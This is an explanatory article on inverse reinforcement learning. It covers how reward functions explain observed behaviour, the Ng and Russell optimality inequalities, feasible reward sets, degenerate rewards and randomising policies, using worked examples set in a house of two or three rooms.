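# Inverse Reinforcement Learning: Which Reward Functions Explain Observed Behaviour

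## What does inverse reinforcement learning ask?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of finding a reward function that explains an agent's observed behaviour in a known or estimated environment. A reward function assigns a number to each situation the agent can be in, or to each action it can take there. The working assumption is that the agent acts to collect as much reward as it can over time. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes the reward function, and an algorithm finds by trial and error a way of acting that earns a lot of reward. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) describes a reinforcement learning algorithm as a mapping from rewards to behaviour, and IRL as the inverse of that mapping.

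The computer scientist Stuart Russell posed the problem in a 1998 paper, *Learning agents for uncertain environments*. An observer has measurements of an agent's behaviour over time in a variety of circumstances, measurements of the agent's sensory inputs, and a model of the physical environment, including the agent's body. The observer must then determine the reward function that the agent is optimising. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) trace the version of the problem used in control theory to Rudolf Kalman's 1964 work. They also show that economists who infer people's preferences from sequences of choices independently arrived at much the same mathematics.

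### Environments, policies and values

The standard setting is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities P(s' | s, a) of reaching state s' after taking action a in state s, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and a reward function R. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) calls an MDP without its reward function an environment. A policy π gives the agent's action, or its probabilities over actions, in each state.

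A simple example environment has two rooms, A and B, and the state is the room the agent is in. In either room, the agent can "stay" or "switch" to the other room. Both actions are deterministic, and γ = 0.9. Suppose for now that R(A) = 0 and R(B) = 1, so the agent earns one point for every step it begins in B.

The discount factor fixes how much later rewards count. A point one step from now is worth 0.9 today, a point two steps away 0.81, and an endless stream of single points adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The value function of a policy gives the expected discounted total from each starting state s₀ = s:

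V^π(s) = E[ R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + … ]

Nobody has to sum the infinite series. The total from s is the reward now plus the discounted total from wherever the agent goes next, which is the Bellman equation for a policy (the sum runs over next states s'):

V^π(s) = R(s) + γ Σ P(s' | s, π(s)) V^π(s')

This is one linear equation per state, and the system has exactly one solution when γ is below 1. Under the policy "switch in A, stay in B", or "go to B" for short, the equation for room B is V(B) = 1 + 0.9 V(B), so V(B) = 10. The equation for room A is V(A) = 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.

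To see whether the agent could do better, one needs the value of departing from the policy for a single step. The Q-function gives the value of taking action a now and following π from then on:

Q^π(s, a) = R(s) + γ Σ P(s' | s, a) V^π(s')

In room A, switching is worth 9, while dawdling for one step and then going is worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. In room B, staying is worth 10, and stepping out and coming back is worth 1 + 0.9 × 9 = 9.1. So no one-step departure pays in either room. In an MDP this is enough to make the policy optimal, meaning that no other policy has a higher value from any starting state. Its values then satisfy the Bellman optimality equation:

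V∗(s) = max over a of [ R(s) + γ Σ P(s' | s, a) V∗(s') ]

With two rooms and two actions there are only four policies that leave nothing to chance, and the same arithmetic gives all their values.

| Policy | Value from A | Value from B |
|---|---|---|
| Switch in A, stay in B ("go to B") | 9 | 10 |
| Stay in both | 0 | 10 |
| Switch in both | 4.74 | 5.26 |
| Stay in A, switch in B | 0 | 1 |

The policy "stay in both rooms" earns as much as going to B if the agent starts in B, but it earns nothing if the agent starts in A, so it is not optimal.

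The reward in this example depends only on the room, so it is a state-only reward, R(s). A state-action reward, R(s, a), depends on the action as well. In *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Arora and Doshi (2018) also list a form R(s, a, s') that depends on the next state, s'. Within one environment, this form can be replaced by its average over next states, which is a state-action reward.

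The choice between R(s) and R(s, a) matters because a result proved for one form can fail for the other. Under a state-only reward, both actions in room A bring the same immediate reward, R(A), which cancels when the agent compares them, so one action can be better than the other only because of what it leads to. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of university lecture slides by Oh, uses this cancellation to derive the condition for optimality. A state-action reward can also reward the action itself. For example, an agent that likes walking might have R(s, switch) = 1 and R(s, stay) = 0 in both rooms. A state-only reward can't represent this because it gives both actions in a room the same immediate reward. Amin and Singh use state-only rewards, while the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) uses state-action rewards.

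### Why look for the reward

Two years after Russell's paper, he and Andrew Ng gave the problem its first full mathematical treatment in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000). One of their two reasons for wanting to recover the reward was scientific. Researchers were already using reinforcement learning to model how people and animals learn, and a lecture at McGill University (2024) cites their examples of foraging bees and singing birds. Such a model needs a reward function, but it is hard to know in advance how a bee weighs, say, nectar against distance flown. IRL would infer those weights from the bee's flights.

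The other, practical reason was that a machine could learn a task from someone who already does it well, which the field calls apprenticeship learning. Gleave and Toyer (2022) observe that specifying a reward is often easier than spelling out a policy, but it can still be hard. Arora and Doshi give the example of a car merging onto a crowded motorway. A designer might give +1 for each action near the junction that narrows the speed difference with the car already in the lane, and −1 for each that widens it. The merging car then learns to match speeds, but the reward doesn't depend on how closely it cuts in, so the designer has to add a term and tune again. Drivers balance these concerns every day without writing them out, and recordings of their driving are available to learn from. In a prominent early demonstration, researchers used IRL to recover an expert pilot's preferences over 24 features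 of helicopter flight, then trained a remote-controlled helicopter on the resulting reward until it could perform advanced manoeuvres.

Ramachandran and Amir distinguish between wanting the reward as "a goal by itself" and wanting it as a step towards a policy. The algorithm in Abbeel and Ng's *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004) is designed for the second purpose. It is guaranteed to end with a policy that performs close to the expert's, as measured by the expert's own unknown reward, but it may never recover that reward. This is enough for training a helicopter, but not for a biologist who wants to know which reward explains the flight paths she observes.

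An engineer who only wants a good policy could copy the expert's directly, using ordinary statistical methods to fit a rule from states to actions, without assuming that the expert optimises anything. Ng and Russell argued for inferring the reward function instead because it is often "a much more parsimonious description of behavior", a line Rawat and Rust quote. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* quotes a stronger claim from the same paper, that the reward function is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". The McGill lecture lists this claim as a presupposition, which seems accurate.

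How much more compact a reward is than a policy depends on how much information the environment contributes. In the two rooms, the reward is no more compact, since it and the policy each have two entries. In a city of ten thousand junctions, a policy for reaching the station needs an instruction at every junction, while the reward can be a single number attached to the station, because the street map contains the rest of the information. Rewards for real tasks can be much longer. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of, a model of route choice for Google Maps, has 360 million parameters. Its developers fitted them to 110 million trips and report routes 16 to 24 per cent better by their measure. Rewards are often more compact than policies, but no theorem guarantees it.

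The argument that rewards transfer better than policies is stronger, and the two-room example supports it. Suppose someone rewires the house so that "stay" now moves the agent and "switch" keeps it where it is. An agent that copied the policy "switch in A, stay in B" stays in A forever if it starts there. If it starts in B, it moves to A and never returns. The values of A and B under this policy drop from 9 and 10 to 0 and 1. An agent given R(A) = 0, R(B) = 1 and a description of the new wiring works out the new optimal policy and gets 9 and 10 again. Russell argued, as Arora and Doshi report, that even slight changes to the environment, such as more noise in the transitions, are likely to spoil a policy but leave the reward intact.

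Economists rely on the same property to predict the effects of untried laws. Denmark has long taxed new cars heavily and with little variation, so there was almost no record of how drivers respond to a lower tax. Rawat and Rust describe how Gillingham and colleagues estimated car owners' preferences under the existing tax and then computed how the same owners would behave under other taxes. They concluded that a lower tax on new cars with a higher one on petrol would leave most Danes better off, raise more revenue and cut emissions. Such a prediction depends on the accuracy of the recovered preferences, and a reward that fits behaviour perfectly under the old rules can still lead to wrong predictions under new ones.

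### What the observer has to go on

The most informative kind of data is the agent's full policy, which specifies what it does in every state, including states it seldom or never reaches. Two of the three algorithms in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* assume this policy is known. This assumption simplifies the mathematics, but the full policy is rarely available outside a laboratory.

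The available data is usually a set of sampled trajectories, which are records of states and actions such as "A, switch; B, stay; B, stay". Ng and Russell wrote their third algorithm for this case, which they called the more realistic one. A trajectory can contain much less information than a policy. If the agent starts in B and stays there for a thousand steps, the record fits the policies "go to B" and "stay in both" equally well, because the agent was never observed in A. Amin and Singh therefore treat a trajectory as a partial policy, defined only on the states it visits. A reward is consistent with the record if it makes at least one completion of that partial policy optimal.

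Stated comparisons are another kind of evidence, in which the observer asks the agent which of two options it prefers. The options can be ones the agent never faces in practice. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained programs to play Atari games and a simulated robot to do backflips, with people contributing only their judgements of which of two pieces of behaviour was better. Stating a preference can also be much easier than demonstrating it. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* gives the example of a person who wants coffee at eight every morning, and who could say so instead of getting up to make it at eight for several days while a machine watches. IRL in the strict sense uses only behaviour. Comparisons are still relevant because the classical conditions for representing preferences by numbers are conditions on comparisons, and behaviour reveals only some of those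 comparisons.

### When a reward explains a behaviour

"Explains" has a precise and rather thin meaning here. A reward function R explains a policy π in a given environment when π is optimal under R, or in terms of the Q-function, when

Q^π(s, π(s)) ≥ Q^π(s, a) for every state s and every action a.

By this test, the reward function R with R(A) = 0 and R(B) = 1 explains "go to B". It does not explain "stay in both", which gives up 9 points when the agent starts in room A. A reward function can pass the test without having caused the behaviour or corresponding to anything inside the agent. If an agent goes to B and stays there except for even a rare random slip, its behaviour is not optimal, so R does not explain it. Many later methods therefore assume noisy optimality, where better actions are more probable but not certain.

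The test is very lenient in another respect, because "optimal" allows ties. If R(A) = R(B) = 1, the agent earns a point per step whatever it does, so every policy is worth 10 from either room and every action in every room has a Q-value of 10. All four policies in the table therefore pass. Every policy also passes under R = 0, or any other constant reward, in any environment. A reward under which every policy is optimal is called a degenerate reward. Because it fits any behaviour, it doesn't help us understand why the agent acted as it did.

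More data cannot rule out the zero reward. Amin and Singh point out that it remains consistent with any sequence of experiments, even if the observer may redesign the environment each time. A better algorithm could not reliably identify agents whose true reward is constant, either. Such an agent is indifferent to what happens, so it may behave exactly like an agent that wants to be in B. An algorithm certain to return "constant" for the indifferent agent would then have to return it for the other as well. Amin and Singh's definition of success therefore lets an algorithm output anything when the true reward is constant, and judges it only on the other cases.

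Many reward functions can explain the same behaviour, even if we exclude constant ones. For example, R(A) = 0, R(B) = 5 explains "go to B", and so does R(A) = −3, R(B) = 2. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* calls the problem "inherently ill-posed" for this reason. In 1998, Russell asked for *the* reward function that the agent is optimising, but behaviour in one environment does not identify a single function. In 2000, Ng and Russell began their work on the problem by describing the entire set of reward functions that make a given policy optimal.

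## Which reward functions make a given policy optimal?

Suppose an observer knows the environment and the agent's complete policy, which takes one action in each state. Suppose also that there are finitely many states and actions, and that the reward depends only on the state. For this case, *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* gives an exact test of whether a reward function makes the policy optimal. The test is a set of linear inequalities, so checking a candidate takes only arithmetic, and the set of candidates that pass has a simple shape.

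### The Ng and Russell theorem

The theorem is easiest to state when the policy's action has the same name in every state. Renaming actions doesn't change an MDP, so the observer can relabel them in each state so that the policy always takes a1. For the policy "go to B" in the two-room example, a1 means "switch" in room A and "stay" in room B, and a2 means the other action in each room.

Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the result. For a discount factor strictly between 0 and 1, the policy that always takes a1 is optimal if and only if

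(P_a1 − P_a)(I − γP_a1)^(-1) R ≥ 0 for every other action a.

R is a column vector with one reward per state. P_a is a square matrix whose entry in row s and column s' is the transition probability P(s' | s, a). P_a1 therefore gives the transitions under the policy, and P_a gives the transitions if the agent takes a instead. I is the identity matrix, and the exponent −1 denotes the matrix inverse. The left-hand side is a column vector with one entry per state, and "≥ 0" means that every entry is at least zero.

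The inverse (I − γP_a1)⁻¹ equals the infinite sum I + γP_a1 + γ²P_a1² + …, and its entry in row s and column s' is the expected number of visits to s' by an agent that starts in s and follows the policy, with a visit after t steps weighted by γ^t. Each row adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ = 0.9.

Multiplying by P_a1 − P_a compares taking a1 now and continuing with the policy to taking a once and then returning to the policy. The row for state s lists how many more discounted visits each state receives in the first case than in the second, counting from the next step. The theorem requires that the sum of these differences, weighted by reward, is never negative.

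### Proof from the Bellman equations

The proof has three steps. The first expresses the value function in terms of the reward. Written for all states at once, the Bellman equation for the policy is

V = R + γP_a1 V, so (I − γP_a1) V = R, so V = (I − γP_a1)^(-1) R.

The inverse exists because the equation has only one solution. If two column vectors solved it, their difference D would satisfy D = γP_a1 D. Each entry of P_a1 D is a weighted average of the entries of D, so the largest absolute value in D would be at most γ times itself. Since γ < 1, D must be zero.

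The second step compares actions. The policy passes the one-step test when Q(s, a1) ≥ Q(s, a) for every state s and action a, or

R(s) + γ(P_a1 V)(s) ≥ R(s) + γ(P_a V)(s).

R(s) cancels, and dividing by γ leaves (P_a1 − P_a)V ≥ 0. Substituting the expression for V from the first step gives the theorem's inequality.

The one-step test is equivalent to optimality. Suppose no single departure from the policy increases expected discounted reward, and an agent follows some other policy for n steps before switching back to the original. Its last departure gains nothing, so it would do at least as well by switching back one step earlier. The same reasoning applies to each earlier departure, back to the start. Rewards after step n contribute at most a fixed multiple of γ^n to the total, which shrinks to zero as n grows, so following the other policy forever gains nothing either. Conversely, if taking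 some action a once in state s and then following the original policy gives more expected discounted reward than taking a1, an agent that takes a on every visit to s does strictly better from s than the original policy, so the original was not optimal.

The strict version replaces "≥" with ">". If every entry is strictly positive for every other action, the policy is the only optimal one, because deviating from it in any state lowers the expected return from that state. If some entry is zero, the agent can take the other action in that state without lowering its expected return, so a second policy is optimal too.

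### The two rooms, and a third

For "go to B", action a1 leads to room B from either room and a2 leads to room A. With room A first and a semicolon between rows, the matrices are

P_a1 = (0 1; 0 1), P_a2 = (1 0; 1 0), P_a1 − P_a2 = (−1 1; −1 1).

For γ = 0.9, the table of discounted visits is

(I − γP_a1)^(-1) = (1 9; 0 10).

An agent that starts in A spends one step there and the equivalent of nine in B, and an agent that starts in B spends all ten in B. With R(A) = 0 and R(B) = 1 this gives the values 9 and 10 found earlier. Multiplying the two matrices gives

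(P_a1 − P_a2)(I − γP_a1)^(-1) = (−1 1; −1 1),

so both rows state the same condition, −R(A) + R(B) ≥ 0, or

R(B) ≥ R(A).

If R(B) > R(A), "go to B" is the only optimal policy. The discount factor doesn't matter, because any γ strictly between 0 and 1 gives the same product. The observer learns only the order of the two rewards from the policy, not the size of the gap between them.

The result is less obvious when the agent has to pass through one room to reach another. Put three rooms A, B and C in a row, with the actions "left" and "right", which leave the agent where it is if there is a wall in the way. Suppose the agent always goes right. There are three states and one alternative action, so the theorem gives three inequalities:

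- from room A, R(A) ≤ 0.1 R(B) + 0.9 R(C);
- from room B, R(A) + 0.9 R(B) ≤ 1.9 R(C);
- from room C, R(B) ≤ R(C).

The middle inequality follows from the other two, so it rules out no further reward functions. The other two allow R(A) = −2, R(B) = −10 and R(C) = 0, under which the agent crosses B, the worst room, to reach C, the best. Crossing gives a return of −11, while staying in A forever gives −20. If R(A) is −0.5 instead, staying gives −5 and crossing gives −9.5, so crossing is no longer optimal.

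Here the discount factor does matter. For a general γ the first inequality is R(A) ≤ (1 − γ)R(B) + γR(C), and at γ = 0.5 the reward (−2, −10, 0) no longer satisfies it. An observer who assumes the wrong discount factor will therefore test candidate rewards against the wrong inequalities.

### A cone around the constant rewards

With |A| actions, the theorem gives |S|(|A| − 1) inequalities, one for each state and each action not taken there. Each requires a fixed row of coefficients times R to be at least zero. If a reward function is a point in a space with one axis per state, each inequality restricts it to one side of a flat boundary through the origin. The reward functions that satisfy every inequality form a convex cone, so adding two of them, or multiplying one by a positive number, gives another that satisfies them all. If one reward function explains the behaviour by making B appealing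 and another by making A unpleasant, any weighted mixture of the two also explains it.

The cone always contains the constant rewards. The two futures compared in each row have the same total of 1/(1 − γ) discounted visits, so the row's coefficients add up to zero, and a constant reward satisfies every inequality with equality. Adding a constant to any reward therefore changes none of the inequalities, so the cone extends infinitely in both directions along the line of constant rewards. In the two-room case, the cone is the half-plane R(B) ≥ R(A), with that line as its edge. In the three-room case, fixing R(C) = 0 removes the freedom to add a constant and leaves a flat wedge, R(B) ≤ 0 and R(A) ≤ 0.1 R(B), whose tip is the zero reward.

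Komanduru and Honorio describe the same geometry by plotting each row of coefficients as a point and looking for a flat surface through the origin that has all the points on one side. The direction perpendicular to that surface is a reward that explains the policy. The first of their three classes of IRL problems, which they describe as having no non-zero reward that makes the policy optimal, is empty because non-zero constant rewards always satisfy the inequalities. The important distinction is whether some reward satisfies all the inequalities strictly. For some policies none does, and for some of those only constant rewards satisfy them at all.

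Because the inequalities are linear, Ng and Russell could write their method for choosing one reward from the cone as a linear programme, which standard software solves quickly.

### Rewards that depend on the action

The proof used the cancellation of R(s), which fails once the reward depends on the action. The corresponding result for state-action rewards is in some ways simpler. Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards*, study the feasible reward set, which contains all the reward functions under which the observed policy is optimal in the given environment. They credit Ng and Russell with the implicit description of this set, by inequalities on Q-values, and add an explicit formula for its members. A state-action reward is feasible if and only if it has the form

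R(s, a) = V(s) − γ Σ P(s' | s, a) V(s') − ζ(s, a),

where V is any function of states and ζ is a penalty that is zero for the action the policy takes and at least zero for every other action.

The derivation takes two lines. By the definition of the Q-function, any reward satisfies

R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ Σ P(s' | s, a) V(s')
= V(s) − γ Σ P(s' | s, a) V(s') − [V(s) − Q(s, a)],

where V and Q are the policy's own value function and Q-function. The bracket is the loss from taking a once instead of following the policy. It is zero for the policy's action, and the policy is optimal exactly when it is never negative, so the bracket is the penalty ζ.

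Conversely, the formula gives a reward R for which the policy is optimal, whatever V and non-negative penalties are chosen. The penalty is zero for the policy's own action, so for that action the formula becomes the Bellman equation, whose only solution is the policy's value function. V is therefore that value function, and ζ(s, a) is the return lost by taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. Because this loss is never negative, no such departure increases the return, so the policy is optimal.

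The observer can therefore assign any values to the states and still find a reward that explains the behaviour. Metelli and colleagues point out that the policy determines where penalties may appear in the formula, while the environment determines the part built from V. This second part is an instance of potential shaping.

For the policy "go to B" with γ = 0.9, an observer who chooses two state values and two penalties, one for staying in A and one for switching in B, can calculate all four rewards. Each row of the table gives one feasible reward function.

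| Values of A, B | Penalties in A, B | R(A, switch) | R(B, stay) | R(A, stay) | R(B, switch) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 10 | 0.9, 0.9 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 100, −50 | 10, 10 | 145 | −5 | 0 | −150 |
| 9, 10 | 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 1.9 |

The first row is the original state-only reward. The second penalizes any action the policy does not prescribe, so it restates the policy as a reward.

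In the third row, being in A is worth 100 and being in B is worth −50, yet the agent goes to B and stays because it gets 145 for moving there and would lose 150 by leaving. A state-only reward could explain this policy only if B was at least as rewarding as A. If the reward can also depend on the action, we can't tell from this behaviour which room is better to be in.

The reward in the last row is degenerate, because every policy is worth 9 from A and 10 from B. Leaving B earns 0.9 points more than staying (1.9 instead of 1), but it puts the agent in A, which is worth one point less than B. After discounting, that loss is 0.9, which cancels the gain. Any choice of V gives a degenerate reward when all the penalties are zero, so the degenerate state-action rewards form a family with |S| free numbers, of which the constant rewards are only a small part.

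### How large is the feasible set?

The explicit form makes it easy to count. A state-action reward consists of |S||A| numbers. For a policy that takes one action in each state, the formula has |S| free values and |S|(|A| − 1) penalties, and

|S| + |S|(|A| − 1) = |S||A|.

The totals match, and no reward is counted twice, because a reward determines the policy's value function and hence the penalties. Values and penalties are therefore another way to write down a reward function, and the reward is feasible exactly when none of the penalties is negative.

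So the feasible set has full dimension. If a reward has strictly positive penalties, the observer can change all of its |S||A| numbers slightly, in any direction, and the policy remains optimal. Observing the whole policy leaves a solid, unbounded region of candidates rather than a measure-zero set, such as a line in a plane, which would exclude almost all of them. In the two rooms, the observer starts with four unknown numbers and, after seeing everything the agent would do, still has four, two of which have a known sign.

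Each deterministic policy has a solid cone of this kind. Every reward function has at least one deterministic optimal policy, so together the cones fill the space of rewards. They overlap only along their boundaries, where policies tie. In the two-room example, four cones divide a four-dimensional space. If every entry of the reward must lie between −1 and 1, some policies are in general optimal for a larger volume of rewards than others, as Lazzati and Metelli (2025) point out in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*.

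A policy that randomises has a lower-dimensional feasible set. An optimal agent mixes two actions only if they are equally good, so every action that the policy takes with positive probability must have zero penalty. The dimension is then |S| plus the number of state-action pairs that the policy never uses. If an agent in the two rooms flips a coin in A and always stays in B, the feasible set has dimension three. If it flips a coin in both rooms, only the two-dimensional family of degenerate rewards remains. Under exact optimality, the odds make no difference, so an agent that stays in A one time in a hundred has the same feasible set as one that stays half the time.

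Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, explain these dimensions geometrically. They describe a policy by its occupancy measure, the discounted share of time that the agent spends on each state-action pair. Under the policy "go to B", an agent starting in A spends 0.1 of its time switching in A and 0.9 staying in B. The occupancy measures of all policies form a polytope, a many-dimensional solid with flat faces. A reward function is a direction in the same space, and a policy is optimal when no other point of the polytope lies further in that direction. Each corner is the furthest point in many directions, so a policy at a corner is optimal for a solid cone of rewards. A point in the middle of an edge is furthest only in directions perpendicular to the edge, which is why randomising removes a dimension.

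This picture requires the policy to be optimal only from the starting position, not from states it never reaches. This is a weaker condition than the one in the Ng and Russell theorem, so more rewards satisfy it. Suppose the agent starts in B and stays there, and the reward is R(B, stay) = 1, R(B, switch) = 0, R(A, stay) = 0.5, R(A, switch) = −10. Staying in B is worth 10 points and leaving it at most 4.5, so the reward explains everything the agent does. But if the agent were in A, staying there would be optimal under this reward, so "go to B" is not optimal in both rooms. Lazzati and Metelli define the feasible set by the visited states alone, which suits an observer who has only trajectories.

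The explicit form changed what some researchers want an IRL algorithm to estimate. Earlier methods each used some criterion to choose a single reward. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) describes a series of theoretical papers after 2021 that instead estimate the whole feasible set, which postpones the choice of one reward. Some of these papers use a fixed number of steps instead of discounting, so the formula has a separate V for each time step and no γ. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) prints this version with a plus sign before the next-state term, but the derivation requires a minus.

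### When the environment is only estimated

Both descriptions assume the observer knows the transition probabilities. In practice, the observer often estimates them from data, and then the choice between state-only and state-action rewards also matters in another way.

Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that with state-action rewards a small error in the transition probabilities changes the feasible set only slightly, provided the observer has identified which actions the expert takes. With state-only rewards, a small error can change the set a lot. In their two-step counterexample, the observed action leads to state s₊ or s₋ with nearly equal probability, and the alternative action leads to each with probability one half. The agent's choice implies that s₊ is at least as rewarding as s₋ if the observed action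 reaches s₊ slightly more than half the time, and the reverse if it does so slightly less than half the time. An arbitrarily small estimation error can therefore reverse the conclusion.

A state-action reward avoids the jump because it can reward the action itself. If s₊ is worth 1 and s₋ is worth −1, lowering the chance of s₊ from just above a half to just below it makes the observed action slightly worse than the alternative. A tiny bonus for taking the action makes up the difference, so a reward very close to the original still explains the choice. Being able to reward actions directly therefore keeps the estimate stable, although it also prevented the observer from saying which room was better.

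State-only rewards are safe from such reversals when they satisfy the inequalities by a wide enough margin. Komanduru and Honorio assume that some reward, scaled so that the absolute values of its entries add up to 1, satisfies every inequality by at least β. If estimation errors shift no coefficient by more than β/2, their algorithm returns a reward that passes the test under the true transition probabilities. The margin in the two-room example is 1, so even a crude estimate is enough. In their simulations with five states, five actions and randomly generated transitions, the margin was about 0.0032. The number of samples their guarantee requires grows with 1/β², which is nearly 100,000 at that margin.

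## Is there a reward function for every behaviour?

A constant reward makes every policy optimal, so every policy has a reward function that explains it, but that explanation is useless. A stricter requirement is that the observed policy be the only optimal one under the reward. A requirement that is easier to satisfy is that the reward make the policy optimal and be non-degenerate, meaning that at least one other policy does worse. Whether such rewards exist depends on what the reward is a function of, whether the agent randomises, and whether its choices depend on the past.

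### Paying the agent to follow its policy

If the policy takes one action in each state and the reward may depend on the action, there is always a reward that singles the policy out. Take any such policy π and set

R(s, a) = 1 if a = π(s), and R(s, a) = 0 otherwise.

No reward exceeds 1, so no policy can have a value above 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). An agent that follows π receives 1 at every step, so it reaches this maximum from every state. Any other policy has some state s where it takes a different action from π with probability q > 0. From s, its expected reward at the first step is only 1 − q, and it can't make up the difference later because no later reward exceeds 1. Its value from s is therefore at least q below the maximum, so π is the only optimal policy.

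The proof does not use the transition probabilities, so it works in any environment. It also works for any discount factor below 1 and for policies with no apparent purpose. Suppose someone tosses a coin once for each junction in a city to decide whether a robot will always turn left or right there. The robot may circle the same block forever, but its policy is still the only optimal one for some reward function. The existence of a fitting reward therefore cannot by itself show that the robot wants anything.

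This indicator reward is the policy written out in ones and zeros. It lacks both advantages that Ng and Russell claimed for rewards, because it is no shorter than the policy and doesn't transfer. In the rewired house, where "stay" moves the agent and "switch" keeps it in place, an agent that starts in A and maximizes the indicator reward for "switch in A, stay in B" keeps pressing "switch" and never leaves A. With the reward R(A) = 0, R(B) = 1, the same agent goes to B.

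The construction also works for only one policy at a time. If a designer accepts several policies and wants a reward that makes exactly those optimal, there may be no such reward, even among state-action rewards.

### Rewards that depend only on the state

A state-only reward cannot depend on the agent's action, so some policies are optimal only under degenerate rewards. The smallest example is an agent in the two-room house that always switches between rooms A and B.

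In room A, both actions bring the same immediate reward, so switching is optimal only if being in B is worth at least as much as being in A, or V(B) ≥ V(A). In room B, switching is optimal only if V(A) ≥ V(B). The two values are therefore equal. The Bellman equations for this policy give

R(A) = V(A) − γV(B) and R(B) = V(B) − γV(A),

so the rewards are equal too. The inequalities in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* lead to the same place. At γ = 0.9 their two rows of coefficients are about 0.53 × (−1 1) and 0.53 × (1 −1), which require R(B) ≥ R(A) and R(A) ≥ R(B).

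A person who paces between two rooms for exercise has an ordinary motive, but a reward attached to rooms can't represent it because the motive is about walking. Such a reward can't single out "stay in both" either. So two of the four policies in this house have a state-only reward that singles them out, while all four have a state-action reward that does.

In a bigger house, state-only rewards single out a much smaller share of the policies. Suppose there are ten rooms with a door between every pair, and at each step the agent can go to any room or stay put. A policy names one destination for each room, so there are ten billion policies. A state-only reward depends only on where an action leads, and every room can be reached from every other, so an optimal agent always goes to a room with the highest reward. Only the ten policies that name the same destination for every room can therefore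 be uniquely optimal. A policy with several destinations is optimal only if they all tie for the highest reward. The 3,628,800 policies that use every room as a destination are therefore optimal only under constant rewards. The other 9,996,371,190 policies are each optimal under some non-constant reward, but never uniquely optimal.

A state-only reward can sometimes explain pacing, depending on what else the agent could have done. Suppose three rooms A, B and C are in a row, the actions are "left" and "right", and the agent can stand still only in the end rooms, by moving into the wall. Going back and forth between A and B, and going left from C, is uniquely optimal for R(A) = 0, R(B) = 1, R(C) = −1. The agent likes B best but cannot stay there, so it goes to A, the better of the two neighbouring rooms. The movement is the same as in the two-room house, but here the agent cannot stay in its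 favourite room, so leaving it is not evidence against the reward.

### Three regimes, and a correction

Komanduru and Honorio sort all finite problems with state-only rewards into three regimes. They plot each row of inequality coefficients as a point in a space with one axis per state. The regime depends on where the origin lies relative to the convex hull of these points, which is the smallest convex shape that contains them all.

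- In Regime 1 the origin is in the interior of the hull, and they conclude that no non-zero reward makes the policy optimal.
- In Regime 2 the origin is on the boundary. Non-zero rewards exist, but none makes the policy strictly optimal.
- In Regime 3 the origin is outside the hull, and infinitely many rewards fit, including some that make the policy strictly optimal.

They leave out problems in which a row is all zeros. This happens when an alternative action has the same effects as the policy's action, like a second door into the same room. A state-only reward can never favour one of these actions over the other.

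The conclusion about Regime 1 cannot be right as it stands, because non-zero constant rewards always satisfy the inequalities. The error is in the definition of the regime, which no IRL problem satisfies. Each row of a transition matrix adds up to one, so the coordinates of every plotted point add up to zero, and all the points lie on one flat surface through the origin (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three). Their hull therefore has no interior in the surrounding space for the origin to lie in. "Always switch" falls into Regime 2 under the printed definitions, and the guaranteed non-zero reward is R(A) = R(B) = 1.

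The repair is to measure the interior within the flat surface and replace "non-zero" with "non-constant". All three cases then occur, but the middle one needs a new example, which adds a cellar C to the two-room house. From C, the agent can either climb to A or stay. It always climbs out, and then switches between A and B forever.

| Policy | Position of the origin within the flat surface | State-only rewards that make the policy optimal |
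|---|---|---|
| Always switch, two rooms | Inside the hull | Constant rewards only |
| Leave the cellar, then always switch | On the edge of the hull | R(A) = R(B) ≥ R(C), never uniquely optimal |
| Go to B, two rooms | Outside the hull | R(B) ≥ R(A), uniquely optimal if R(B) > R(A) |

In the cellar example, the reward function R(A) = R(B) = 0, R(C) = −1 explains why the agent leaves the cellar but not why it paces upstairs. A reward function can therefore be informative about one part of a behaviour and degenerate about the rest.

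The correction doesn't damage the paper's main results, since Komanduru and Honorio assume a strict margin there and so work entirely in Regime 3. It does affect their warning that in Regime 2 a small error in the estimated transition probabilities can move the problem into either neighbouring regime, so that no finite sample can settle which regime it is in. The cellar example behaves like this. If the observer estimates that "stay" in room A has a one per cent chance of dropping the agent into the cellar, some rewards make the whole policy uniquely optimal. If the observer assigns that one per cent to "switch" in room A instead, only constant rewards remain. But the warning doesn't apply to "always switch" in the two-room house. Small errors there leave the origin well inside its segment, so an observer with a moderate amount of data can be confident that only constant rewards fit.

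### Agents that randomise

An optimal agent randomises only between equally good actions, so it would do just as well by always choosing one of them. Whenever a randomising policy is exactly optimal, some deterministic policy is therefore optimal too, and no reward of any form can make the randomising policy the only optimal one.

An observer can get closest by extending the indicator reward to give 1 for every action that the policy ever takes in a given state and 0 for the others. The policy is then optimal, but so is every other policy that takes only those actions. If an agent in the two-room house tosses a coin in A and always stays in B, this reward explains why it never leaves B but not why it tosses the coin.

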